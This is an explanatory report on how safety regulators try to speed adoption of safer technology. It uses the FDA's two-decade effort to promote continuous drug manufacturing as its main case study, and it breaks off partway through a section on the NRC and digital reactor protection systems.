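# When safety regulators encourage new technology rather than only restricting it

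## What it means for a safety regulator to encourage a technology

Safety regulators are public agencies that protect people from dangerous drugs, machines, vehicles and industrial plants. Most of their work is forbidding, inspecting and approving. Some have also tried to speed up the adoption of technology they thought was safer than what firms were using, but firms have often been slow to respond.

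The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must approve a drug before a company can sell it in the United States, and its review covers the manufacturing process as well as the drug. The agency also urges companies to adopt "advanced manufacturing", meaning newer production methods such as making tablets in one continuous stream instead of in separate batches. Its officials expect these methods to catch faults earlier and so prevent some drug shortages. In 2014 it set up a programme in which companies can discuss a new method with its staff before they apply for approval. Few drugs made this way have been approved since. *Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the number of approvals involving advanced manufacturing at 16 between 2015 and October 2022. In 2021 alone the FDA approved more than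 800 applications for brand-name and generic drugs.

So companies had an invitation from the very agency whose approval they needed, and most of them let it lie.

### The regulator's tools

Encouragement covers a good many measures, and it is easy to confuse them with the compulsory ones.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Any measure meant to raise adoption of a technology without requiring it | A city cuts the property tax of homeowners who fit sprinklers |
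| Gating | Forbidding a product, process or change until the regulator has approved it | A homeowner may not build an extension before the council grants a permit |
| Mandate | A legal duty to adopt a technology or reach a result by a date | Landlords must fit smoke alarms by 1 January |
| Technology-forcing | Setting a requirement that existing technology cannot yet meet, so that firms must develop something better | A government tells fridge makers to halve electricity use in five years, when no fridge on sale comes close |
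| Performance standard | A rule that states the result to be reached and leaves the means to the firm | A fire door must hold back flames for thirty minutes, whatever its material |
| Guidance | A regulator's published account of what it will accept, which does not bind firms as a rule does | A tax office publishes a leaflet on the receipts it accepts for a home office |
| Regulatory relief | Loosening an existing duty for firms that adopt the favoured technology | A restaurant with automatic fridge alarms gets one hygiene visit a year instead of two |
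| Sandbox | A supervised trial in which a firm tests something new under agreed and sometimes relaxed conditions | A town lets one company rent out electric scooters in a single district for six months |
| Safe harbour | A promise not to penalise a firm, or hold it liable, if it meets stated conditions | The law shields a passer-by who gives first aid in good faith from a lawsuit |

Guidance, relief, sandboxes, safe harbours, early meetings with the regulator, grants and public praise all count as encouragement, because a firm can pass them up without breaking the law. Gating and mandates do not, because they compel firms. A performance standard is a way of writing a rule, and it can help a newcomer by not naming the old equipment.

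One law can use several of the compulsory tools together. The Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1970, required states to meet the national air standards that protect health within three years, but left each state to decide which polluters would carry the burden. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court heard an electric company's complaint about the sulphur dioxide limits Missouri had adopted under the Act. The company argued that cost and the state of technology made its share impossible. The justices held that federal officials could not reject a state's plan on such grounds, because Congress had written the requirements "to force regulated sources to develop pollution control devices" that might look infeasible at the time, an approach known as technology-forcing.

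The same agency may decide whether to allow a technology and also encourage it, as the FDA does. Some people worry that an agency that has praised a product may judge it too kindly. The same worry led the United States to separate nuclear promotion from nuclear regulation. Britain has given some of the work of encouragement to a separate body, the Regulatory Innovation Office, which works to reduce regulatory barriers in areas including drones, engineering biology, space launch and AI in healthcare.

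### Why restriction alone can freeze technology

In the classic statement of the problem, *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), the lawyer and engineer Peter Huber wrote that regulators treat old and new dangers by different procedures. For an old danger, the agency must set a standard and support it with evidence, and firms carry on as before until it does. In 1980, for example, the Supreme Court overturned a workplace limit on benzene because the safety agency had not shown a significant risk. For a new danger, the agency acts as a gatekeeper. The applicant must prove safety, and the agency can refuse merely because it does not know enough.

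An old method stays in use by default, while its replacement must be shown to be safe at the applicant's expense. In Huber's illustration, a pesticide whose licensing tests cost $20 million never reaches the regulator if its maker expects to earn only $19 million from it, however safe it is. Delay costs the applicant sales while its patents run down, but a firm waiting for a stricter standard on its old equipment saves money every month that the agency takes.

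Huber also complained that gatekeepers are often not allowed to compare a new product with existing ones. When the FDA reviewed aspartame, it had to find that the sweetener met an absolute level of safety. Evidence that aspartame was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale, would not have been enough. This problem persists to some extent. King's College London's *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth* summarises a report in which Willetts, drawing on his experience at the Regulatory Innovation Office, describes regulators that define risk narrowly and struggle to account for reductions in risk elsewhere.

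Huber was writing as an advocate, and his claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace went beyond his evidence. Better evidence comes from medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. Over several decades, it moved some established types of device into a less strictly regulated class and left similar types where they were. Rogers (2025) compared the two groups in *Regulating the Innovators*. After a move from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison devices. Serious adverse events also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance.

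The result on innovation is firmer than the result on safety. *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler's response to an earlier version of the study, described the safety findings for this group as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. The devices were also established types whose faults engineers largely understood, and Rogers warns that easing the rules early in a technology's life can raise risk.

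Gating can give buyers useful information, a benefit Huber leaves out. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and American rules for devices and found signs that the stricter American testing gave buyers valuable information, although testing also makes entry slower and more expensive. A hospital may buy a new device more readily because the device had to pass a hard test. The case against gating is strongest where the new method replaces a riskier old one and experts already understand how the new method fails.

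### The firm's decision

In simplified form, a firm that is weighing a new method adopts it if

**B − C − D × R − q × L > 0**

Here B is the firm's private benefit, and C is its cost of switching. D is the number of extra months of review the firm expects, and R is the profit it loses in each month. The regulator refuses with probability q, and L is the loss if it does.

In an invented example, a new method would bring in $60 million (B) and cost $30 million (C), and the firm expects two extra months of review at $20 million a month, with no risk of refusal. The sum is 60 − 30 − 40 − 0, or minus $10 million, so the firm keeps its old method even though the new one would bring in twice what it costs. If the extra review takes one month, the sum is plus $10 million and the firm switches. But a 5 per cent chance of refusal with $200 million at stake would take off that $10 million and leave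 the firm with nothing to gain.

For an average drug, $20 million a month is probably too high. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2024), in *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development*, estimate that each day of delay loses about $500,000 in sales, or some $15 million a month. The same researchers put lost sales at about $800,000 a day, or $24 million a month, in a white paper, *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (2025). Lost profit is smaller. They were mainly disputing a much older estimate of $4 million to $5 million a day, which is based on the best-selling drugs of the early 1990s and is still quoted in the industry. A manager who believes the old figure will turn down new methods that would be profitable. R also applies in full only to a product that is waiting to go on sale. A firm that changes how it makes an existing product can usually keep selling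 the old version during the review, and loses only some months of savings.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in FDA approval than the devices that followed it. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* puts that delay at 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. That suggests regulators can reduce much of the delay. Doing so takes staff, however, and Lord Willetts told a UK Parliament committee that almost every regulator he speaks to would like to do more and lacks the capacity.

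A legislature can also reduce the cost of delay by extending patent protection, even if assessment takes just as long. A patent's term runs from the date of filing, so each extra month of assessment shortens the period of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent.

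The firm has to guess D and q. Economists call this regulatory uncertainty: the firm doesn't know whether, when or on what evidence the regulator will accept something new. All 15 of the companies and industry bodies that GAO interviewed agreed that they faced it with advanced manufacturing. Stern distinguishes uncertainty about the technology itself from uncertainty about what an application should contain, and *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies this distinction to medical software in Europe. Guidance can remove the second kind fairly cheaply. If uncertainty lasts too long, firms may leave the field. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops in which companies suspended further investment once decisions took longer than six years.

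The formula overstates the case for adopting the new method now because it leaves out the option to wait. Hall and Khan (2003) point out in *Adoption of New Technology* that a firm usually chooses between adopting now and deciding later, not between adopting and never adopting. Because the firm cannot recover most of the cost of switching, it does well to wait until the benefit is comfortably above the cost. Regulation adds a reason to wait. If the first applicant spends seven extra months teaching the agency what to ask, its rivals can follow with a shorter D and a smaller q without having to teach the agency themselves.

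B leaves out the new method's effect on public safety unless someone pays the firm for it. Suppose the method in the example would also spare patients harm worth $50 million. With two months of delay, society overall would gain $40 million from the switch, but the firm would still lose $10 million, so it would decline. This gap matters most for what might be called safety-improving methods, which mainly lower or reveal risk, such as better tests, monitors or control systems. Much of their benefit goes to people outside the firm.

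Customers can close the gap by paying more for the safer product, governments can close it with grants, and courts can close it by making firms pay for injuries. Rogers found that when the FDA moved devices from its middle regulatory class to its least strict one, makers lost a legal defence that had rested on their compliance with FDA requirements, and serious adverse events fell, mostly at larger firms with enough assets to be worth suing. This suggests a drawback of safe harbours, which lower L for a firm that tries something new but may also weaken its reason to take care.

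The other tools change other terms. Early meetings and guidance shorten D and reduce q. A grant reduces C, and relief from another duty adds to B. A mandate changes the firm's comparison between the old and new methods, because keeping the old one now brings a penalty.

### How to judge uptake

Uptake is the share of firms, plants or products that could use a technology and do. Comparing 16 approvals with more than 800 does not give that share, because the first figure covers almost eight years and the second covers one, and nobody has established how many of the 800 products would have suited the newer methods. The gap is wide enough to show that uptake was low, but not to measure it.

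Uptake also depends on the time since launch. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills, and Hall and Khan note that the curve may level off well before everyone has adopted the technology. Adoption can be slow even without a regulator involved. Hall and Khan cite a 1995 study of American car-parts suppliers by Susan Helper, who found that firms with much to gain from computer-controlled machine tools, but without a stable customer base, bought them in fewer than half of cases. Low uptake five years after an agency's invitation may therefore be normal.

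The hardest part of judging whether encouragement works is knowing what would have happened without it. In 2022 the FDA said of its support for advanced manufacturing that "recent data suggests the program is working". A year later GAO concluded that the agency could not tell. FDA staff had found that drugs made by continuous manufacturing were approved faster than similar drugs made in batches, but their comparison included only five of the 16 approvals. It also covered only companies that had applied, not those deterred by the prospect of delay. GAO asked for proper targets. The FDA has since set some, such as having programme staff present at five or more industry events a year and publishing particular guidance documents, and GAO has marked its recommendation as implemented. Those targets measure the agency's effort, so the FDA could meet them all even if no factory changed its methods.

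Rogers could estimate an effect because the FDA changed the rules for some devices but not for similar ones. An agency that encourages a technology seldom leaves such a comparison group, because it invites the whole industry at once. Researchers then have to rely on weaker evidence, such as the reasons firms give, the record before and after the measure, and how similar technologies fared under different treatment.

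Seven attempts suit that last kind of comparison. They concern drug factories, nuclear plants, freight train brakes, automatic train control, banks' search for money laundering, emergency braking in cars, and wastewater treatment. In each, public officials favoured a newer technology that firms or local utilities could at first decline, and the inducements ranged from published advice to money. The set includes automatic emergency braking because it spread quickly. If every case were slow, any feature they shared would look like a cause of slowness, and there would be no fast case to test it against. Encouragement may not explain the fast case, however, since carmakers may have been about to fit the brakes anyway.

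## Drug factories: the US Food and Drug Administration and continuous manufacturing

Drug companies have long made their products in batches, and most still do. Since 2002 the FDA has encouraged them to adopt newer methods that it expects to produce fewer faulty drugs. It has offered advice, early meetings, research grants and a special legal status for new technology, but has left the decision to the companies. Continuous manufacturing is the method they have most often brought to the agency.

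### From batches to a continuous line

A batch factory makes tablets in separate steps. Workers weigh out the drug substance (the ingredient that treats the disease) and the inactive powders, then blend them for a fixed time, such as ten minutes. They send samples to a laboratory. The powder then waits in containers for the next machine or travels to another plant, sometimes in another part of the world. A press turns it into tablets, the laboratory tests samples of the tablets, and the company releases the batch for sale if they pass. The waiting and shipping can add weeks or months.

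One weak point is the fixed blending time. *PAT* (2004), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, points out that ingredients can meet the official standards for chemical identity and purity and still differ physically, for instance in particle size. Ten minutes in the blender may be right for one delivery of powder but not the next. The laboratory finds the problem only afterwards, and only if its samples include some of the badly mixed powder.

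On a continuous line, feeders pour the ingredients into a mixer at a steady rate, the blend flows into the press, and finished tablets come out while fresh powder goes in. Instruments measure the material as it moves, and the line can divert any that falls outside the limits. Production can take days instead of months. To make more, the company runs the line for longer. The paperwork still refers to batches, defined as a set quantity of material or a set running time.

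Process analytical technology is the FDA's term for measuring quality during production instead of testing for it afterwards. A sensor may sit in the flow of powder, a side stream may carry some of the material past an instrument and back, or a worker may test a sample beside the machine. These measurements allow a factory to run a blender until the powder is evenly mixed, rather than for a fixed time. If the data are good enough, the company may use them instead of the usual final laboratory tests to decide whether the product can be sold. The FDA calls this real-time release. Makers of some heat-sterilised drugs have used a similar approach since 1985. Batch factories can use the sensors too, but a continuous line depends on them much more because it doesn't pause to wait for laboratory results.

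The FDA thought continuous manufacturing was safer partly because constant monitoring can detect a failing machine before it breaks down and a drift in quality before it spoils a whole batch. Fewer people handle the product, so there are fewer chances for human error. The method can also help prevent drug shortages, because it reduces the factory quality problems that often cause them and because a line can run for longer when demand jumps.

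These arguments are sensible, but they are mostly about engineering and don't show that batch-made tablets were doing patients much harm. The FDA acknowledged in 2004 that conventional manufacturing had succeeded in supplying good medicines. Continuous manufacturing also brings new risks. *Advancing Innovation*, the final chapter of a 2021 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warns that merging several steps into one removes the checks between them, so quality depends more on the control system. Processes that recycle material can also let impurities build up. The safety gain was probably real but modest, and much of it, such as a lower risk of shortages, would go to patients and hospitals, while the manufacturer would pay for the new plant.

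### Two decades of invitations

In August 2002 the FDA began an initiative to modernise its approach to drug manufacturing. One aim was to have the officials who review applications work with those who inspect factories, so that a company would not satisfy one group and then face objections from the other. The agency put reviewers, compliance officers and field investigators on one team and started training them in the new methods. By February 2003 it had evaluated one trial submission, and four more companies had expressed interest, according to its progress report *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century*.

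The FDA then wrote in its 2004 guidance that companies had been hesitant to introduce new systems and often blamed regulatory uncertainty, and that many manufacturing procedures had in effect become "frozen" because changing them meant a submission to the agency. When Ali Afnan, an FDA scientist, presented the new framework in London that December, he listed removing "regulatory fear/uncertainty" first among the aims (Afnan (2004), in *PAT*).

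The FDA allowed companies to try out an experimental sensor on a production line without notifying it first. It also said that, except in unusual cases, it did not intend to inspect the research data from such a trial. This mattered because a better sensor may reveal oddities in a product that has always passed its tests, and a company might prefer not to know about them if an inspector could read the results. The agency also said that a firm that adopted the technology for one product would not have to adopt it for others.

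Four years later, few companies had adopted process analytical technology. *Even with Perks, PAT Implementation Remains Stalled* (2008), a survey of 434 people in the industry by the trade magazine GEN, reported that about 3 per cent had already implemented it and about 20 per cent were doing so. Around 58 per cent were considering it for new processes and 43 per cent for existing ones. Asked what stood in the way, 72 per cent named the time it would take and 65 per cent a shortage of staff. Just over half were unsure how regulators would treat the information, and 35 per cent thought the technology would increase their regulatory risk.

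A trade survey is a rough guide, but the most common obstacles in this one would have existed without any regulator. The FDA had written its guidance to remove a particular worry, yet half the respondents still had it.

In 2014 the agency then tried a more personal approach, a programme of early meetings called the Emerging Technology Program. To join, a company sends a proposal of no more than five pages, and the agency decides within 60 days whether to accept it. The company then meets review and inspection staff. Talks can start before the company has chosen a drug. Officials may visit the site, and members of the programme's team take part in the review when an application arrives.

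In July 2015 the FDA approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis treatment from Vertex Pharmaceuticals and the first drug made by a continuous process to reach the US market. In 2016 it let a company switch an existing drug from batch to continuous production for the first time. The FDA issued draft guidance on continuous manufacturing in 2019 and final guidance, developed with foreign regulators, in 2023. Two of the industry representatives GAO interviewed complained that guidance can come too late to be useful. The complaint is fair, but an agency that writes detailed guidance before it has seen any applications is likely to get it wrong.

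Congress added the most formal measure in December 2022, when it created the Advanced Manufacturing Technologies Designation Program. Drug makers, contract manufacturers and firms that only develop the technology can ask the FDA to designate a manufacturing method. The method must be novel, or use established technology in a novel way, and it must substantially improve manufacturing while keeping the drug's quality at least as good. The FDA has 180 days to decide.

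### How much changed

Of the 16 approvals involving advanced manufacturing up to October 2022, 12 were for continuous manufacturing. In 2023, FDA officials put the share of drug applications that use any advanced manufacturing technology at less than 1 per cent (Fisher, O'Connor and colleagues, *Removing Regulatory Hurdles for Continuous Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*).

By May 2026 the count for continuous manufacturing had reached 17. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*, reported the figure from a talk by one of the same officials and described it as significant growth. Van Arnum (2026), in *The State of the State*, explains that the figure counts approved regulatory submissions, and that one drug can have more than one.

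The growth is hard to see in the yearly rate. The twelve approvals in the seven years or so after Orkambi averaged a little over one and a half a year, and the five since then have averaged about the same or slightly fewer. If the early approvals had reassured the rest of the industry, Hall and Khan's S-curve of adoption should have begun to turn upwards by now, and it hasn't.

Interest has grown more quickly. The Emerging Technology Program had accepted 112 proposals by October 2022 and 191 by December 2025, so acceptances rose from about 14 a year to about 25. Continuous manufacturing accounts for 72 of the 191, followed by new types of individual processing step (27), analytical methods (25) and sterile production (24). Some of these may lead to approvals later, because companies can enter the programme years before they have a drug to submit. Others will not, and FDA officials told GAO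 that some companies had worked with the programme on a new method but never filed an application, for reasons unrelated to the method.

Makers of food, petrochemicals and bulk chemicals have used continuous processes for many years, but they are a poor comparison for judging whether regulation held drug companies back. A petrochemical plant makes one product in enormous volumes, whereas a drug factory may need only small amounts, and suppliers did not offer continuous equipment at a suitable scale until the past two decades. Other innovations in drug manufacturing are a fairer comparison. Thomas Ransohoff, an executive at the drug manufacturer Resilience, estimated that innovations such as single-use bioreactors (disposable vessels for growing cells) take 10 to 20 years to catch on, according to the National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2022),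 the proceedings of a 2021 workshop. By that measure, the adoption of continuous manufacturing is slow but not yet unusual, eleven years after Orkambi.

### What companies told the auditors

GAO looked into the reasons between January 2022 and March 2023. Its staff read FDA documents, spoke to officials and interviewed ten drug companies and five organisations that represent or work closely with drug companies. Each of the ten companies had an approved product made with advanced technology, was seeking approval for one, or expected to do so soon. GAO warned that their views do not represent the whole industry.

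The interviewers took a list of regulatory problems from the 2021 National Academies report, which the FDA had commissioned, and asked how much each one affected the use of the new methods. They did not ask an open question about what was holding companies back.

| Regulatory problem | Stakeholders who called it a challenge (of 15) | An example they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries' regulators | 14 | One company deals with 15 major and 50 minor regulators, and a new method could cause delay at any of them |
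| Expertise, capacity and culture at the FDA | 14 | Reviewers who don't know a technology ask questions that are irrelevant to it |
| Review of technology only within a product application | 13 | Approval of a method for one drug does not settle whether the FDA will accept it for another |
| Regulatory definitions | 11 | Small production units spread over several places may not fit the definition of a manufacturing establishment |
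| Changes to a drug already on sale | 11 | Switching to a new method takes staff and time, and the length of the review is hard to predict |
| Guidance | 10 | Broad wording leaves room for different officials to read it differently |

With only 15 interviews, the difference between 14 and 13 means nothing, and even the difference between 14 and 10 means little. Stakeholders also agreed much less on some particulars. Fourteen saw a problem with expertise, capacity or culture, but seven said that reviewers can lack knowledge of the technology, and only three said that this can lengthen a review.

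The study's design probably overstates the role of regulation. GAO deliberately left out economic and technical obstacles, so its counts cannot show whether regulation matters more than cost. Companies shown a list of complaints about their regulator are also likely to agree with many of them. On the other hand, the sample included firms that had adopted the technology or were trying to, but none that had given up after considering the regulatory risk, and those firms might have complained more.

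The complaint about foreign regulators deserves more attention than it usually gets, because those regulators limit what any one agency can achieve. A company that sells worldwide needs approval for its manufacturing process in every market. The National Academies found that companies often respond by meeting the strictest standard that any country applies, since making different versions for different countries complicates supply. So even if the FDA removed every doubt about its own position, a global company might keep making drugs in batches. Speakers at an FDA-supported workshop made the same point in 2023, and regulators in several regions agreed on guidance that year, partly to address this problem.

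### The business case and the 2022 audit

FDA officials gave GAO a different account. They said that most of the factors in a company's choice are outside the agency's control, and that the main one is whether the investment will be profitable. They also considered some of the regulatory problems to be perceptions that the facts did not support.

There is good support for the claim that weak incentives slow the adoption of new manufacturing methods. The National Academies judged that poor incentives were likely to be at least as great a barrier as any technical or regulatory hurdle. Eleven of GAO's 15 stakeholders agreed that companies would be slow to adopt new methods without a strong business case. Patients and insurers pay for the drug, whatever method the factory used. When a treatment cannot exist without a new process, as with some cancer drugs that join an antibody to a toxic molecule,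 companies develop the process and regulators help them. When the old process would work, companies mostly keep it.

But a firm's business case already accounts for regulation, because the firm subtracts the costs of delay and possible refusal before it decides, as in the adoption formula above. In a 2019 discussion that GAO cites, participants from 11 large biopharmaceutical companies rarely saw a business case for new manufacturing technology, and it was not uncommon for a company to go back to a traditional method before filing because of the regulatory risk it perceived.

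Generic drugs are the hardest case for continuous manufacturing and the one that matters most for shortages. They account for about 90 per cent of US prescriptions, and 67 per cent of the drugs in shortage between 2013 and 2017 had an approved generic version. Yet by mid-2023 no generic drug made by continuous manufacturing had won approval. Generic companies have thin margins and much less time to recover the cost of a new plant, because the first to file may get 180 days without generic competition, against five years for a brand-name drug with a new active ingredient. They may also make several products on one line, and changing the line would mean reformulating and seeking approval for each one.

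Fisher and colleagues cite an analysis concluding that continuous production of tablets in the United States would be a better investment than batch production in China or India, even for generic companies. If that were clearly true, generic companies would probably be building such plants by now. Either the estimate leaves out costs that the companies can see, or the saving is real but the risk of going first outweighs it.

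The FDA responded to the worry about delay with a 2022 audit of approval times for tablets and capsules. Its published summary compares six applications using continuous manufacturing, one of them for a product that the same firm can also make by batch, with 134 batch products. The FDA approved the continuous applications nine months sooner on average, and the drugs reached the market twelve months sooner after submission. It approved all six in the first round of review. Fisher and colleagues report smaller median leads of three months to approval and four to market, which are less affected by a few very slow batch applications. They estimate the extra early revenue at $100 million to $500 million.

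This is a weaker answer to the companies than it looks, mainly because of which drugs were included. Four of the six had Breakthrough Therapy status, which the FDA gives to promising drugs for serious diseases and which speeds up their review. They might have moved through review just as quickly if the company had made them in batches. All the companies had also used the Emerging Technology Program, so the results cover only applicants who had taken the agency's help.

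FDA officials told GAO that the group was small because they could find comparable batch drugs only for certain continuous products, and because they needed drugs that had been on sale long enough to have a record after approval. GAO counts five applications in the group, not six. These are reasonable grounds for a small study, but they mean it doesn't cover 3D printing, sterile filling or other methods. The audit also excluded applications still under review, where any long delays would be found.

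According to its own tracking, the FDA approved all 16 applications involving continuous manufacturing within their review deadlines. The fear that a new method will add a long delay therefore seems exaggerated, at least for a well-prepared company that talks to the FDA first.

One result in the audit supports the companies. Inspectors visiting factories before approval raised more process-related issues at continuous plants than at batch plants. The FDA suggested that its own limited knowledge of continuous plants may have contributed, and expected the number of issues to fall as it gained confidence.

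Much of the problem is money, so at the 2021 workshop Kelvin Lee, who directs a public-private institute for biopharmaceutical manufacturing, proposed tax incentives and a longer period of market exclusivity for the first products made with advanced methods. Two speakers from Duke University's health policy centre went further and suggested that regulators could set a date after which they would no longer approve older technology. The FDA has not imposed such a mandate, and its officials have had to reassure companies that they are not requiring continuous manufacturing. Generic companies had feared that they would have to adopt it if the maker of the original drug did.

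During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA and another federal agency worked with industry on two applications to use fully automated filling lines for a drug that treats a complication of the disease. The incentives lined up because everyone involved wanted the drug quickly and the new method was a way to get it. FDA officials credit the approvals with helping to avoid a potential shortage.

### Why the first user carries the risk

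The FDA reviews a manufacturing method only as part of an application for a particular drug. This makes sense for safety, because a process that works well for one tablet may ruin another. But it makes things harder for the first company to use a new method.

The first company to use a method has to work out what evidence the FDA will want, pay for studies that may prove unnecessary, and answer questions from reviewers who have not seen the technology before. If the review stalls, the drug is delayed too. Gintaras Reklaitis, who chaired the National Academies committee, called this a double risk, because the company needs approval for a new technology and a new product at the same time. Rivals that adopt the method later avoid much of this burden.

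A good method can fail this way. Suppose a method would save $8 million on each of ten drugs, or $80 million in all, but the first application would cost an extra $30 million in studies and delay. The method would gain $50 million across the ten drugs but lose $22 million on the first. A company that owned all ten would have reason to go ahead, but if ten companies owned one each, each would do better to wait for another to start.

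Some firms reduce the risk with what one of GAO's interviewees called a "bridging" strategy. The company first wins approval for a drug made by ordinary batch production and starts selling it. Later it applies to move that drug to a continuous line, and then does the same with the next drug. The FDA never has to judge a new drug and a new method together, and if the review takes a long time, the company keeps selling the batch version.

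Bridging makes sense for a single firm, but it is a slow way for an industry to adopt a new method. The company switches only after launch, when it has already built or rented a working batch process, and the remaining gain may be too small to justify the change. The FDA must approve a major process change before the company can sell drugs made the new way, and the company often needs approval from many foreign regulators too. Because these decisions arrive at different times, the company may have to keep extra stock or run both processes. One interviewee said that FDA reviewers ask questions about such a switch that they would not ask about a traditional method.

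The National Academies recommended that the FDA find ways to consider technologies outside individual product applications. The Emerging Technology Program already allowed this to some extent. FDA officials told GAO that the program's team comments on methods that aren't tied to a specific drug, but conceded that these comments are less specific because the company can't yet describe the risks of a particular product.

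The designation programme goes further in the same direction, but it has produced few results so far. The FDA's *Advanced Manufacturing Technologies Designation Program* (2025), the agency's first report to Congress on the subject, lists 18 requests by 16 October 2025. The FDA had granted three and was still reviewing nine. The centre that regulates biological products such as vaccines and cell therapies had granted all three. The centre responsible for most ordinary medicines had received five requests and granted none. Nobody had yet submitted a drug application that used a designated technology.

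It is early to call this a failure. The FDA published the programme's final guidance only on 31 December 2024. In April 2025, Cellares became the first company to announce a designation, for an automated system that makes cell therapies (Tobolowsky and Schwartz (2025), *FDA Begins Granting Advanced Manufacturing Technology Designations*). A drug that uses the system would need time to get through development. In December 2025, the Swiss manufacturer Lonza (2025) received a designation for a cell therapy platform and said it expected this to reduce regulatory uncertainty.

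The reasons for refusal are more worrying than the low count. The biologics centre turned down requests that lacked quality data from full-scale production. A developer may have trouble producing such data before a drug company agrees to use its technology, and the drug company may be waiting for the designation. Both centres also refused methods that were not novel enough. The law requires novelty, but as a result the programme rewards invention more than wider adoption. A proven type of continuous line, which is what the FDA would most like ordinary manufacturers to buy, may be too familiar to qualify. A designated method must also still pass review in each drug application. BioSpace's *AMT designation takes first steps amid uncertain benefits* reports that specialists in cell and gene therapy were unsure how the new status would fit with the regulatory advantages a company can already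 seek.

### The leaders and the reviewers

Senior FDA officials have spoken in favor of new manufacturing methods at conferences for two decades, funded research on them and described innovation as part of the agency's mission. But companies deal mostly with the reviewers who read their applications and the inspectors who visit their plants. The National Academies reported "a disconnect between the podium and the practice of front-line regulators", and said that it weakened companies' confidence that a new technology would not disrupt the review schedule. Banks describe a similar disconnect in their dealings with examiners.

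The reviewers' working conditions explain a good deal of this. Drug companies pay fees that help to fund the FDA, and in return the agency commits to deadlines, such as acting on 90 per cent of certain applications within ten months. A reviewer who meets an unfamiliar process has to learn it in that time, largely by sending the company questions, and each round takes time that both sides lack. Reviewers also have little to gain from leniency. If they let through a process that later produces bad tablets, the mistake is visible, while the burden of an unnecessary question falls on the company.

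The size of the gap is uncertain. Only one of GAO's 15 stakeholders said directly that the leadership's enthusiasm had not always carried over to review staff. Many of the people who advised the National Academies were advocates of new technology, so they may have noticed every instance of resistance. Rohin Mhatre, a senior vice president at Biogen, told the 2021 workshop that he had met very little resistance from regulators when the science was strong. But Biogen is a large company with experienced staff, and a smaller firm might have found the same questions harder to answer.

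The FDA has tried to close the gap mainly through training. Its researchers teach inspectors about 3D printing every year, and the Emerging Technology Program's team, which had about 30 members in 2021, passes on what it learns to other reviewers. The National Academies wanted the team to have dedicated staff and independent funding, and wanted ordinary reviewers and inspectors to rotate through it. Officials told GAO that they did not need to train the whole workforce, since the programme was receiving only about 19 proposals a year. Training only some staff is a reasonable use of public money, but it also keeps the problem going, because companies hold back partly for fear of reviewers who don't know the technology, and reviewers don't learn it because few companies apply.

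The agency has broken that circle once. A technology can "graduate" from the programme when several companies have submitted enough applications and ordinary reviewers can handle it without special help. Continuous direct compression, in which a single line measures out powders, mixes them and presses them into tablets without a break, entered the programme in 2015 and graduated in 2021, after several companies had been willing to go early. Lines that run from raw chemicals to finished tablets raise different questions, because they never produce a separate drug substance for the reviewer to assess, and the companies that build them will have to teach the FDA again.

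## Nuclear plants: digital safety controls at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Owners of American nuclear plants have also been slow to adopt digital controls, which most other industries took up decades ago. Their reactors came with analog controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, has rewritten its guidance several times to make digital replacements easier to approve. Yet when it approved a digital protection system for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania in January 2026, the NRC (2026) noted that much of the operating fleet still relied on analog controls.

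The NRC had a stronger reason for caution than the FDA had with continuous manufacturing, because a single software fault can disable all of a reactor's backup channels at once.

### What the protection system does

A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and reactor power. If one of them passes a safe limit, the system inserts control rods, which stop the chain reaction. A companion system starts emergency equipment, such as the pumps that inject cooling water when pressure in the reactor falls too low. Both systems may go years without being needed and then have to work within seconds.

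Plants therefore install several copies, or channels. The digital protection system at the Oconee plant in South Carolina has four channels, each physically separate and with its own power source, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor shuts down when any two of them detect a problem, so a single failed channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

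*Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a National Research Council study requested by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reported that analog equipment had done this job satisfactorily. The main worry was its age. Parts wear out, circuits drift from their settings, and fewer and fewer suppliers were stocking spares. Digital electronics hold their calibration better, measure more accurately and can test themselves while the plant runs.

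By 2016 the NRC's staff were more worried about ageing equipment. In a draft plan, *Agency-wide Digital Instrumentation and Controls Action Plan to Improve Regulatory Processes* (2016), they reported that emergency shutdowns due to failing safety equipment and false starts of emergency systems were both becoming more frequent. They thought the ageing equipment could eventually affect safety if owners did not deal with it. Keeping the old analog controls therefore carried some risk, although they were still doing their basic job.

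### One fault in every copy

Suppose that each of four channels fails to respond to one emergency in a thousand, and that the failures are independent. Two working channels are enough to shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if at least three channels fail together. The chance of that is about

**4 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000004**

or four in a billion.

Now suppose the four channels are computers running the same program, and the program mishandles a combination of readings that occurs in one emergency out of 10,000. All four computers receive nearly the same readings, so they all make the same mistake. The system now fails in about one emergency out of 10,000, or 25,000 times as often as before. More computers with the same program would not help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, or in older documents a common-mode failure.

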